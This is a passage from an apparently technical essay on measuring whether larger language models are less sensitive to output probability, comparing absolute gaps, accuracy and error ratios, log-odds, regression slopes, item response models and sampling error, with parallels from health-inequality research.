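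A constant gap therefore means something different for each measure. Suppose a smaller model has accuracies of 60% and 40% on the two kinds of answer, and a larger model makes half as many errors on each, raising the accuracies to 80% and 70%. The error ratio stays at 1.5, but the absolute gap falls from 20 points to 10, and the accuracy ratio and log-odds gap also fall.

### Two worked comparisons

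The acronym and shift-cipher tests show how far the measures can diverge on real data. The accuracies are for the most and least likely answers in each test.

| Test | Model | Likely answers | Unlikely answers | Absolute gap (points) | Accuracy ratio | Error ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | GPT-3.5 | 39% | 18% | 21 | 2.17 | 1.34 | 1.07 |
| | GPT-4 | 76% | 67% | 9 | 1.13 | 1.38 | 0.44 |
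| Shift ciphers | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% | 38 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.94 |
| | o1-preview | 92% | 47% | 45 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 2.56 |

On acronyms, the effect of output probability is smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5 by three of the measures, but slightly larger by the error ratio. GPT-4's error rate was 38% higher on the rarest words than on the most common ones, while GPT-3.5's was 34% higher. McCoy and colleagues described the effect on GPT-4 as modest, which it is in percentage points.

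On shift ciphers, the accuracy ratio roughly halves from GPT-4 to o1-preview, while the other three measures rise. Both models decoded the same sentences. In their 2024 study of o1, McCoy and colleagues refer to the 2023 paper for the datasets and take the older models' scores from it. However, o1-preview ran at its default settings and GPT-4 at temperature 0. The models' training also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of any difference in size.

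To make the disagreements easier to follow, we can hold the newer model's accuracy on likely answers fixed and calculate what accuracy on unlikely answers would have left each measure unchanged.

| Measure held constant | GPT-4 on acronyms (observed: 67%) | o1-preview on shift ciphers (observed: 47%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ratio | 35% | 23% |
| Log-odds gap | 52% | 62% |
| Absolute gap | 55% | 54% |
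| Error ratio | 68% | 86% |

The gap shrank by a given measure if the observed accuracy is higher than the figure in that measure's row, and grew if it is lower. Whenever the larger model does better than the smaller one on likely answers, the accuracy ratio has the lowest of the four figures and the error ratio the highest. So a fall in the error ratio means the gap shrank by all four measures, and a rise in the accuracy ratio means it grew by all four. Here, the error ratio did not fall and the accuracy ratio did not rise.

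The log-odds gap can side with either ratio because it combines them:

log-odds gap = ln(accuracy ratio) + ln(error ratio).

On acronyms, the first term falls by 0.65 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and the second rises by only 0.02, so the log-odds gap shrinks. On shift ciphers, the first term falls by 0.70 but the second rises by 1.32, so the log-odds gap grows.

### Removable interactions

Statisticians call a difference between two gaps an interaction. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) argued that psychologists often use interactions to draw conclusions their data can't support. His example is a memory experiment in which recall falls more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in the other. The experiment measures the probability of a correct response, but a researcher who concludes that people forget faster in that condition is making a claim about the quality of the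 information in memory.

Loftus drew four possible curves in which better information led to more correct responses. When he used them to convert the responses to quality of information, the difference in forgetting rate between the two conditions remained with two of the curves, disappeared with the third, and reversed with the fourth.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. Over 100 km, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. The same 10 km/h increase saves different amounts of time, although speed determines travel time exactly.

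A change of scale is order-preserving if it never alters which of two accuracies is higher. An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes the two gaps equal. The acronym interaction is removable because GPT-3.5's gap, from 18% to 39%, lies entirely below GPT-4's, from 67% to 76%. Stretching the bottom of the scale can make GPT-3.5's gap larger than GPT-4's, stretching the top can do the reverse, and a scale in between makes them equal. The logarithm of accuracy stretches the bottom, which is why the accuracy ratio shows a smaller gap for GPT-4. The negative logarithm of the error rate stretches the top, and differences on that scale correspond to error ratios.

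Some scale between these two must make the gaps equal. For the acronym data, one such scale is −ln(1.0375 − accuracy), on which both gaps are 0.28. Although nobody has a good reason to use this scale, it keeps all four accuracies in the same order, so we can't conclude from their order alone that output probability affects GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5.

The same reasoning applies to the ciphers, where GPT-4's accuracy ranges from 13% to 51% and o1's from 47% to 92%. These ranges overlap only between 47% and 51%, so a scale can still stretch GPT-4's range below 47% or o1's range above 51%.

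### Patterns that survive every change of scale

The difference between two models' accuracy gaps keeps the same sign under any order-preserving rescaling of accuracy if both of one model's accuracies lie between the other's, or if the two gaps run in opposite directions. Suppose a smaller model scores 60% on likely answers and 40% on unlikely ones. The table shows four possible results for a larger model.

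| Larger model, likely answers | Larger model, unlikely answers | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | grows on every scale |
| 55% | 45% | shrinks on every scale |
| 35% | 50% | reverses on every scale |
| 80% | 70% | depends on the scale |

The first three rows are crossover interactions. On a graph, the lines cross whether model size or output probability is on the horizontal axis. In the first row, for example, the larger model is better on likely answers and worse on unlikely ones.

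The accuracy gap between likely and unlikely answers can shrink on every measurement scale only if the larger model does no better than the smaller one on likely answers. Larger models usually do better on both, so a claim that the gap shrank usually depends on the scale used.

*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) states the broader rule that the smallest effect in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. The three effects here are the average difference between models, the average difference between likely and unlikely answers, and the interaction, which is half the difference between the two gaps. The interaction is the smallest effect for both acronyms (43, 15 and 6 points, respectively) and ciphers (37.5, 41.5 and 3.5 points).

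If a small model scores 0% on both kinds of answer and a larger one scores 40% and 20%, the gap appears to grow on every scale, but the small model's true accuracies on the two kinds may still differ. Wagenmakers and colleagues classify such interactions as borderline, so that researchers can't get a seemingly secure result just by including a condition that is too hard or too easy.

Designs with at least three models and three levels of output probability allow another test, called double cancellation. The numbers below come from an example by Loftus, relabelled as the accuracies of three models.

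| Model | Low-probability answers | Medium-probability answers | High-probability answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Middle | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Large | 50% | 70% | 90% |

In this table, every model is more accurate on likelier answers, and larger models are more accurate at each level of output probability, so the lines would not cross if the results were plotted. Suppose there were a scale on which output probability had the same effect on all three models.

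1. The large model scores higher on medium answers (70%) than the middle model does on high ones (65%). On this scale, moving from the middle to the large model must therefore add more than moving from medium to high answers.
2. The middle model scores higher on low answers (45%) than the small model does on medium ones (35%). Moving from the small to the middle model must therefore add more than moving from low to medium answers.
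3. Together, these steps imply that moving from the small to the large model adds more than moving from low to high answers. The large model should then score higher on low answers than the small model does on high ones.

The larger model scores 50% and the small model scores 55%, so there is no scale on which output probability affects the models equally. The test doesn't show whether the effect shrinks with size. A study with five models and five probability levels has 100 of these tests, and sampling error alone could cause a few to fail.

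Researchers have been slow to adopt these ideas. Wagenmakers and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, at the University of Amsterdam and at a seminar on formal models. Only four recognised that changing the scale could remove one of the interactions. None of 14 introductory statistics textbooks mentioned the problem. Only four of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* clearly crossed.

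One suggested remedy is to match performance in one condition and compare it in the other. Two of GPT-4's tasks happen to be matched, since it scored 83% on likely answers in both Pig Latin decoding and article swapping. On unlikely answers, it scored 28% in Pig Latin and 2% in article swapping. If the two true accuracies on likely answers are equal, the gap is wider for article swapping on any order-preserving scale. To match two models, a researcher could give the larger one longer sentences until it does no better on likely answers than the smaller one. But the models would then be working on different items, which could account for any remaining difference.

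### The parallel with health inequality

Researchers who study health inequality have long debated the same choice of measure, but they compare social groups rather than likely and unlikely answers. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) examines deaths from prostate cancer among Black and white men in the United States. Between 1990 and 2005, the difference between the two death rates fell from 42.3 to 31.3 per 100,000, but the ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38 because the rate fell by 31% for Black men and 36% for white men.

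The acronym results follow the same pattern. GPT-4 made 60% fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on unlikely answers and 61% fewer on likely ones, so the difference between the two error rates shrank while the ratio of the unlikely-answer rate to the likely-answer rate rose slightly.

When rates are rising, the absolute gap can grow while the ratio shrinks. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, obesity rose from 13.8% to 24.1% among less educated American men and from 8.6% to 17.1% among more educated men. The gap grew from 5.2 to 7.0 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41.

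Harper and colleagues argue that choosing between these measures involves a value judgement. Someone who reports only the ratio implicitly treats equality as the only thing that matters, regardless of the overall death rate. They imagine the prostate cancer rates falling to 2.2 per 100,000 for Black men and 1.0 for white men. The ratio would be slightly higher than in 1990, but few people would consider the situation worse, because almost nobody would die of the disease.

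A similar judgement can arise with language models, because unlikely text, such as a rare surname, may belong to particular people. Suppose a system copies names from forms and makes more mistakes with rare surnames. A manager who wants fewer incorrect records would look at the difference in percentage points. A customer with a rare surname might object that the system is still three times as likely to get their name wrong as a common one, even if both error rates have fallen.

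Ratios also require a choice between counting successes and counting failures. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, compared richer and poorer households in 43 countries. In Brazil, the richest fifth of women were 1.38 times as likely as the poorest fifth to have a skilled attendant when giving birth, but the poorest fifth were over 20 times as likely to have none. Attendance rates of 98.6% and 71.4%, for example, would give both ratios. For language models, the ratio of attendance rates corresponds to the accuracy ratio, and the ratio of non-attendance rates corresponds to the error ratio.

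Houweling and colleagues ranked the countries by each of these ratios and found a correlation of −0.47 between the two rankings, so countries that looked relatively unequal by one ratio tended to look relatively equal by the other. The absolute gap and the log-odds gap avoid this problem because counting errors instead of correct answers changes only their sign. *On the Choice of Health Inequality Measure for the Longitudinal Analysis* calls this property the "mirror" condition. A measure without it isn't necessarily wrong. *Understanding the vertical equity judgements underpinning health inequality measures* argues that relative measures of health and of ill health express different ethical positions, each defensible in some contexts.

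Houweling and colleagues also found that average accuracy limits how large each measure can be. With equal numbers of likely and unlikely answers and an average accuracy A above 50%, the accuracy ratio can't exceed 1/(2A − 1). On the ciphers, o1-preview averaged 69.5% over the two sets, so its accuracy ratio could not have been higher than 2.56. No model with that average could have matched GPT-4's ratio of 3.9. Similarly, GPT-4's average of 32% limited its error ratio to 2.78, far below o1's 6.6. The two ratios therefore move in opposite directions partly because of these limits. The absolute gap had similar limits for both models, 64 points for GPT-4 and 61 for o1.

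The limits explain less on acronyms. With an average accuracy of 71.5%, GPT-4 could have had an accuracy ratio as high as 2.33, so the limits did not force the ratio to fall from 2.17 to 1.13.

Houweling and colleagues recommend comparing populations with similar overall levels, for much the same reason psychologists recommend matching. For example, skilled attendants were present at about 55% of births in both Malawi and Peru, but the gap between richer and poorer households was 23 percentage points in Malawi and 60 in Peru.

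The choice of measure can also influence readers who can see the underlying numbers. In *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* (Harper, King and Young, 2013), 40 students saw the death rates of two populations before and after a health programme. Half the students then saw a graph of the difference between the rates, and the rest saw a graph of the ratio. In scenarios where the difference fell and the ratio rose, the ratio group judged that inequality had increased in 70% of cases, compared with 25% for the difference group. Before seeing the extra graph, both groups had made that judgement in about a third of cases. When the two measures moved in the same direction, the type of graph had no detectable effect.

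The sample was small and the diseases were fictional, but the result is a good reason to report all four accuracies and more than one measure. If a paper plots only the accuracy ratio for GPT-4 and o1, readers could think that the problem had halved.

### Matching the measure to the question

A company deciding whether to use a model needs to know how many extra errors rare answers will cause, which it can calculate directly from the absolute gap. In 1,000 acronym requests, GPT-4 would make about 90 more errors if all the answers were rare words than if they were all common ones, and GPT-3.5 would make about 210 more. If a tenth of the requests had rare answers, rarity would add about 9 errors per 1,000 requests for GPT-4 and about 21 for GPT-3.5.

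Loftus's argument doesn't apply to this use, because the company cares about the failures themselves and is not inferring anything about a hidden process. Wagenmakers and colleagues also accept interactions as descriptions of the observed data. However, the absolute gap applies only to requests like those in the test. The same model might have a much smaller gap on an easier task without being less sensitive to output probability.

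When a model is nearly always right, a small gap in accuracy can hide a large difference in reliability. Suppose one model scores 99% on likely answers and 97% on unlikely ones, and a larger model scores 99.9% and 99.5%. The absolute gap falls from 2 percentage points to 0.4, but the ratio of error rates rises from 3 to 5. This ratio shows how much more often a model fails when the answer is unlikely, which matters to someone running a long automated process.

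But when accuracy is near 100%, a few mistakes in the answer key can change the error ratio a lot. If the key is wrong for 1% of the items, the larger model's measured error rates become about 1.1% and 1.5%, and its ratio drops from 5 to 1.4. The ratio also doesn't reflect how large the error rates are, since one error in a million against five in a million also gives 5. For any model that gets nearly everything wrong, the ratio stays close to 1.

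The accuracy ratio is more useful for weak models, especially when a user can check an answer and try again. If attempts are independent, the expected number of attempts to get a correct answer is 1 divided by the accuracy. On acronyms, GPT-3.5 would need an average of 2.6 attempts for likely words and 5.6 for unlikely ones, while GPT-4 would need 1.3 and 1.5. But real attempts are rarely independent. A model may fail repeatedly on the same hard item, and at temperature 0 it will usually repeat its first answer. The accuracy ratio also approaches 1 as both accuracies approach 100%, even if the model makes many times more errors on unlikely answers.

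Researchers studying how strongly output probability influences a model need a measure that doesn't change merely because the model gets better at the task. The log-odds gap is the usual choice, and the Bayesian account gives a reason for it. When only two answers are plausible, as with "come" and "code", the log-odds of the correct one are the log likelihood ratio plus the log prior ratio. Better decoding raises the log likelihood ratio by the same amount for likely and unlikely answers, so the log-odds gap between them stays the same if the prior ratios do.

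That argument assumes that ability and output probability have additive effects on the log-odds of a correct answer, and they may not. Suppose a model solves a share k of the items outright, however rare the answer, and guesses the rest, favouring common text. Its error rate in each condition is then (1 − k) times the error rate of its guesses. As k rises, both error rates fall by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant while the log-odds gap shrinks.

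The acronym results fit this alternative well. GPT-4's error rates were 0.39 times GPT-3.5's on likely answers and 0.40 times on unlikely ones. GPT-4 might therefore have solved about 60% of the items that GPT-3.5 got wrong, whether the answer was likely or unlikely, and been just as biased on the rest. If so, the fall in the log-odds gap from 1.07 to 0.44 would not show that the bias had weakened. The cipher results don't fit, because o1's error rates were 0.16 times GPT-4's on likely answers and 0.61 times on unlikely ones.

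Wagenmakers and colleagues object to treating log-odds as a privileged scale even when log-odds produce a simple pattern, because other plausible scales may not. Loftus adds that a researcher needs to know the exact form of the S-shaped curve that accuracy follows to interpret an interaction that doesn't cross, because the curve is steeper in some places than in others.

A practical response is to repeat the comparison on several plausible scales. On the probit scale, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal one, the gap falls from 0.64 for GPT-4 to 0.27 for o1 on acronyms and rises from 1.15 to 1.48 on ciphers. For the ciphers, one can also assume independent errors over 19.7 tokens and compare log-odds per token. That gap rises from 1.14 to 2.22, much more steeply than the gap in whole-sentence log-odds. Sampling error aside, the finding of a larger effect for o1 than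 for GPT-4 on ciphers is therefore fairly robust to the choice among these S-shaped scales, but the size of the difference depends on the scale.

Researchers should choose the main measure before they see the results. *When the technical is also normative* warns that when several measures are available, analysts may present the one that best supports their conclusion. With the cipher data, an analyst could show progress by reporting the accuracy ratio or the reverse by reporting the error ratio.

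## Comparing regression slopes across models

The gap measures use only the most likely and least likely answers in a test. A regression also uses the answers in between, fits all the models together, and gives a standard error for how much sensitivity to output probability changes with model size.

### A pooled regression

The regression below is the one for the crossed design without input probability and task, plus two terms for differences between models. O_i is again the centred output log probability of answer i, in nats, and S_j the centred base-10 logarithm of model j's parameter count:

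log-odds of a correct answer = α + β_O·O_i + γ₀·S_j + γ_O·O_i·S_j + u_i + v_j + w_j·O_i

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| α | log-odds for an answer of average probability and a model of average size | 0.5 (62% correct) |
| β_O | probability slope for a model of average size | 0.030 per nat |
| γ₀ | gain in log-odds from ten times as many parameters, on an answer of average probability | 1.0 |
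| γ_O | change in the probability slope from ten times as many parameters | −0.010 per nat |
| u_i | how much easier answer i is, for every model, than its probability implies | varies by answer |
| v_j | how much better model j does than its size predicts | varies by model |
| w_j | how much steeper model j's slope is than its size predicts | varies by model |

The last three terms are random effects. The regression treats them as draws from distributions centred on zero and estimates how widely each one varies.

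With these values, two models that differ tenfold in size, at S = −0.5 and S = +0.5, have slopes of 0.035 and 0.025. With the random effects at zero, the smaller model scores 82% on answers 43 nats above the average and 18% on answers 43 nats below it, while the larger model scores 89% and 48%. These two groups of answers are about as far apart in log probability as the high and low rot-13 sets. The tenfold increase in size adds 0.57 to the log-odds of a correct answer in the likely group and 1.43 in the unlikely group.

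If a very weak model gets every answer wrong in some condition, an ordinary logistic regression has no finite best estimate for that condition. McCoy and colleagues had this problem when comparing common and rare task variants, and added a weak Bayesian prior that favours moderate coefficients. In the pooled regression, the random effects pull such a model's slope towards the value expected for its size, so the estimate for that model comes mostly from the other models.

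### Separate p-values

McCoy and colleagues ran a separate shift-cipher regression for each model, and the p-value for output log probability was below 10⁻⁴ for GPT-3.5 and below 10⁻⁷ for GPT-4. Each p-value tests a single model's slope against zero and depends on the slope divided by its standard error, so the smaller p-value doesn't show that the effect is stronger in GPT-4. Both models could have a slope of 0.030, which gives p = 6 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 0.0075 and p = 5 × 10⁻⁸ with a standard error of 0.0055. GPT-3.5 would probably have the larger standard error, because it decoded only 21% of even the likely sentences, and accuracy near zero provides little information about a slope.

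It is equally wrong to infer that two slopes differ because one is significant and the other isn't. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) predicted promotion to associate professor for 301 male and 177 female biochemists. The coefficient for the selectivity of a scientist's undergraduate college was highly significant for men (0.216, standard error 0.061) and not significant for women (0.055, standard error 0.072). The difference between the two coefficients was not significant at the 5% level.

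For independent samples, the test of a difference between slopes b₁ and b₂ is

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

For college selectivity, z is 0.161/0.094, or 1.7. Allison notes that a single regression in which every predictor interacts with the group gives the same slopes as separate regressions, so pooling the data keeps those slopes and also lets us test whether they differ between groups. McCoy and colleagues were asking whether output probability affects each model at all, and separate p-values are enough to test that.

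### Unexplained variation changes the slope

A correct test of the difference can still mislead about sensitivity. Allison's objection starts from a hidden quantity behind each outcome. For a language model, call it the evidence E for the correct answer, and suppose that the model answers correctly when E is above zero:

E = a₀ + a₁·O + σ·ε.

Here a₁ is the true sensitivity, ε is random variation with a standard logistic distribution, and σ scales that variation. Nobody observes E, so a logistic regression fixes the size of the variation and estimates a₁/σ instead of a₁. In this invented example, two models have the same sensitivity, but the variation from factors other than output probability, σ, is twice as large for model B.

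| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity a₁ (per nat) | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Size of other variation σ | 1 | 2 |
| Estimated slope (per nat) | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Accuracy 43 nats above average | 78% | 66% |
| Accuracy 43 nats below average | 22% | 34% |

A researcher would report that model B is half as sensitive to output probability.

At temperature 0, a model's output hardly varies from run to run, so the variation comes mainly from causes that the regression leaves out, possibly including how the tokenizer splits the ciphertext and unusual names in the sentence. If these causes affect one model more, they flatten its slope even when they are uncorrelated with output probability, which would not happen in ordinary linear regression. The item effect u_i does not account for difficulty that is specific to one model.

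Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, used simulations to estimate the size of this effect. The true slope was 1, and she left out an uncorrelated variable with a slope of 0.5, 1 or 2. The estimates fell to 0.95, 0.84 and 0.61. Her approximate formula gives 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67. The formula given earlier for scatter around the reference model is slightly closer, at 0.96, 0.86 and 0.65.

In Allison's data on promotions, an apparent difference in slopes between men and women may reflect a difference in unexplained variation. Each published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, a significant difference that suggests unfair treatment. But the coefficients for women were smaller on every predictor, as we would expect if women's careers varied more for unmeasured reasons. When Allison allowed the unexplained variation to differ between the sexes, he could no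 longer reject the hypothesis that all the underlying effects were equal (p = 0.13).

### Does the hidden quantity matter?

In *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, Kuha and Mills (2017) accept this mathematics but think the worry is usually misplaced. Slopes are incomparable only as estimates of effects on the hidden quantity. A researcher who cares about the observed outcome, such as whether a patient recovers, can compare slopes because the outcome and the slope mean the same thing in both groups. Kuha and Mills examined 84 articles that cited Mood and analysed a yes-or-no outcome. None explicitly distinguished the outcome from a hidden quantity, and a hidden quantity was arguably of interest in only 17%.

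On this view, someone who wants to know how often a model garbles an unlikely sentence can ignore Allison's objection, because output probability does make less difference to model B's accuracy in the example. The objection applies to the claim that a larger model has a weaker internal preference for likely text, since that preference can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from accuracy. Much of the interest in model size concerns claims of this kind.

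Kuha and Mills also point out that the problem can arise within a single group. Suppose the evidence averages 2 for likely answers and 1.5 for unlikely ones, but varies twice as much for the unlikely ones. The log-odds of a correct answer are then 2 and 0.75, so a true difference of 0.5 appears as a gap of 1.25. Shuffled sentences may well vary more in difficulty than natural ones. If so, the slope would exaggerate sensitivity for a model that gets most of the shuffled sentences right and understate it for a model that gets most of them wrong, as GPT-4 did on shift ciphers. Sensitivity could then appear to rise as models improved, even if it had not changed.

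### Average marginal effects

Mood mainly recommends reporting changes in probability instead of log-odds. For a predictor with slope b, the marginal effect on an answer with predicted accuracy p is b × p × (1 − p). The average marginal effect is the mean of these effects over all answers. For example, a slope of 0.030 per nat raises accuracy by 0.75 percentage points per nat when predicted accuracy is 50%.

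The average marginal effect barely changes when a researcher leaves out a variable unrelated to the predictor. In one of Mood's simulations, adding such a variable raised the slope from 0.63 to 1.00, while the average marginal effect went from 0.143 to 0.142. An ordinary linear regression on scores of 0 and 1 gave practically the same figures, so the effect is also easy to estimate. The simplest version of that calculation divides the accuracy gap between the highest- and lowest-probability sets by their 86-nat difference. On shift ciphers, this gives 0.44 percentage points of accuracy per nat for GPT-4 and 0.52 for o1-preview.

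Average marginal effects are absolute differences in accuracy per nat, so they also shrink when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. Mood ran another simulation that held the true slope at 0.5 and raised only the overall success rate. The average marginal effect fell from 0.074 at a success rate of 50% to 0.006 at 98%. Models that improved from 50% to 98% would therefore seem to lose about nine tenths of their sensitivity to output probability, even if their true slope stayed the same.

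Average marginal effects also do not recover the hidden sensitivity when the unexplained variation differs between models. In the example with models A and B, accuracy changes by 0.66 points per nat for A and 0.36 for B, although both have the same a₁. Mood lists average marginal effects as comparable across groups, which is correct when they are used to describe how accuracy changes.

### Explicit variance models

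The other response is to estimate the unexplained variation along with the slopes. Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, extends Allison's method to a family of models with one equation for the outcome and another for the variation. Applied to model size, the log-odds would be

(α + β_O·O + γ₀·S + γ_O·O·S) / exp(κ·S),

where a positive κ means that larger models have more unexplained variation.

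The difficulty is that a smaller slope and a larger variation have the same effect on the data. With two language models, a researcher can separate them only by assuming that some other predictor has the same true effect on both. Suppose separate regressions give these invented slopes:

| Predictor | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Output log probability (per nat) | 0.030 | 0.018 |
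| Answer length (per character) | −0.040 | −0.030 |
| Input log probability (per nat) | 0.010 | 0.006 |

If length truly has the same effect on both models, the larger model has 4/3 times as much unexplained variation. Its output slope is then 0.018 × 4/3 = 0.024 on the smaller model's scale, a fifth below the smaller model's 0.030, so sensitivity has fallen. If input probability has the same effect instead, the larger model has 5/3 times as much unexplained variation, its corrected slope is 0.030, and sensitivity has not changed. Both analyses fit the data equally well. Kuha and Mills conclude that such methods only move the assumptions from one part of the statistical model to another.

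Mood reports a more specific criticism by Williams, that when several effects are weaker in one group, Allison's test can wrongly indicate that the groups differ in unexplained variation instead. This is a serious flaw for comparing language models, because a more capable model might well be less sensitive to length, input probability and output probability alike.

Ratios of slopes within one model avoid the problem, because σ divides both slopes and cancels. For the smaller model in the table, one extra character lowers the log-odds as much as a drop of 1.33 nats in output log probability. For the larger model, it lowers them as much as a drop of 1.67 nats. Output probability therefore matters less relative to length in the larger model, regardless of how noisy either model is. We can't tell from the ratio which of the two effects changed.

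### Item response models

Kuha and Mills recommend that researchers who do care about a hidden quantity measure it with several indicators instead of one. Item response models, a standard tool in educational testing, do this by treating each test item as an imperfect indicator of ability. In the simplest version, the log-odds that language model j solves item i are θ_j − d_i, where θ_j is the language model's ability and d_i is the item's difficulty. The analysis estimates abilities and difficulties together.

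The pooled regression without its interaction and its w_j term is already an item response model. A language model's ability is γ₀·S_j + v_j, and an item's difficulty falls as output log probability rises. The researcher can then ask whether a single difficulty scale fits every language model, which it does if unlikely answers are harder than likely ones by the same amount for all of them.

To test this, the researcher needs anchor items, which have the same difficulty for every model. Suppose that anchors put a small model's ability at 0 and a large one's at 2, and that the small model's results put the difficulty of likely answers at −1 and of unlikely ones at +1. The large model should then score 95% on likely answers and 73% on unlikely ones. If it scores 95% and 55% instead, its log-odds on unlikely answers are 0.2 rather than 1, so these answers are harder for it than its ability implies.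 According to Kuha and Mills, comparing the models' hidden abilities and their spread requires at least two indicators that work identically in both groups. Choosing anchors thus plays the same role as Allison's assumption that one coefficient is equal across groups, but the researcher can include many anchors in a test and check them against each other.

A fuller version multiplies θ_j − d_i by a discrimination parameter, which describes how steeply success on the item rises with ability. A negative γ_O in the pooled regression can therefore mean either that larger models are less sensitive to output probability or that unlikely answers distinguish strong models from weak ones more sharply than likely answers do. No amount of data can distinguish these two descriptions, because they are algebraically the same.

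Fitting an item response model also requires many language models. If J models each try an item once, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is at least 2/√J in log-odds, because a single right-or-wrong response carries the most information at 50% accuracy. With four models, the standard error is at least 1, which is half the difference between likely and unlikely answers in the example. With 44 models, it could be as low as 0.30. This calculation assumes that models fail independently given their ability and the item's difficulty, which is probably untrue of models trained on similar text.

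### Comparison at equal accuracy

Researchers can avoid relying on the logistic curve by adjusting the task until the models have the same overall accuracy. Suppose a small model scores 75% on likely answers and 45% on unlikely ones, and a larger model, given harder items, scores 70% and 50%. Both average 60%. When the averages are equal, the narrower range lies inside the wider one, so the larger model has the smaller gap on all four gap measures.

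Matching the models in this way means that they are no longer tested on the same items. If the harder items are longer sentences, the researcher would also have to choose less extreme ones to keep the difference in log probability between likely and unlikely answers at, say, 86 nats. It is safer to test every model at several lengths, plot the accuracy gap between likely and unlikely answers against overall accuracy, and compare the curves where they overlap. The researcher should choose the lengths using a pilot test, then use new items for the comparison. If the researcher instead picks items because the larger model averaged 60% on them, some will have been selected by chance, and the model's accuracy on them will move back toward its usual level when the test is repeated.

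Matching also does not solve Allison's problem. Models A and B both average 50%, but their gaps are 57 and 31 points, and the difference comes entirely from unexplained variation. An item response analysis keeps the items the same and uses all the data, but it depends on the form of the curve. Matching depends instead on changing the items, so a result that holds under both methods is more convincing than one that holds under only one of them.

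### Separating a slope from a threshold

A study of a different ability shows how these choices work out with many models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as putting a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule gave each question an evidence score from −3 to +3, according to how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal. For each model, they fitted

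P(Yes) = logistic(a × (score − τ)).

The slope *a* measures how well the model's answers follow the evidence. The threshold τ is the score at which it answers "Yes" half the time. Accuracy alone does not separate the two. On another benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called a tool, while Phi-3.5-mini called one on most examples.

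Within model families, the slope generally rose with size. For Qwen3, it went from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Size did not determine the threshold, which was +2.18 for one release of Mistral-Small-24B and −1.10 for another of the same size. Within some families, thresholds moved towards zero as models grew, but Dong and colleagues attribute part of this change to the rising slope. The fitted curve has an intercept of −aτ, where a is the slope and τ is the threshold, so the threshold is the negative of the intercept divided by the slope. With the intercept held at −0.8, the two Qwen3 slopes would give thresholds of 2.4 and 1.4.

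The equivalent threshold in the pooled regression is the output log probability at which a model gets half its answers right. With the invented coefficients, the threshold is at the test average for the smaller model and 40 nats below that average for the larger one. Like a ratio of slopes, it doesn't depend on σ, so it is worth reporting alongside the slope. But it measures ability as well as sensitivity, and it has to be extrapolated for any model whose accuracy never reaches 50%. In 9 of the 21 models whose thresholds Dong and colleagues could determine well, the share of "Yes" answers never reached 50%.

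The logistic curve also described the answers poorly. The share of "Yes" answers jumped between scores of −1 and 0 and was flat on either side, and a step function predicted new answers as well as the logistic did. Accuracy on ciphers might likewise drop at the point where sentences stop being grammatical and barely change elsewhere. Plotting accuracy against output log probability for each model would show such a drop, which can't be seen from a single slope.

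### Sampling error

The standard error of the change in the absolute gap is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over four independent groups of n answers, with accuracies p₁ to p₄. With 100 sentences per condition, the 7-point increase on shift ciphers has a standard error of 8.3 points and a 95% interval from a 9-point decrease to a 23-point increase. With 1,000 words per condition, the 12-point decrease on acronyms from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 has a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% interval from about a 6-point to an 18-point decrease. A study would need about 1,100 sentences per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 7-point change on the ciphers.

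Whether a change is significant also depends on the measure. The table shows each change divided by its standard error, with the two ratios converted to logarithms first. Values beyond about ±2 are significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Shift ciphers, GPT-4 to o1-preview | Acronyms, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | +0.8 | −4.3 |
| Log-odds gap | +1.1 | −4.3 |
| Accuracy ratio | −2.3 | −7.8 |
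| Error ratio | +3.6 | +0.3 |

On the ciphers, the accuracy ratio fell significantly and the error ratio rose significantly, while the other two measures did not change detectably. The error ratio is a rough estimate because o1-preview made only 8 errors on the likely sentences. More data would make each result more precise but would not make them agree.

A change that isn't statistically significant may still be large. To claim that the gap stayed the same, a researcher should choose a margin in advance, such as ±5 points, and check that a 90% interval for the change lies entirely within it. The cipher interval, from −7 to +21, fails this equivalence test. Dong and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether the slope stayed the same when they retrained four models to move the threshold. No slope changed significantly, but the test established equivalence, within ±0.12, for only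 two models and was inconclusive for the other two.

### Shared items

These standard errors treat the models' results as independent, but both models decoded the same sentences. Some sentences are hard for everyone, so the results are correlated, and part of the sampling error cancels in the comparison. If a is the share of items that only the larger model solves and c the share that only the smaller one solves, the variance of the difference in accuracy is

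[a + c − (a − c)²] / n.

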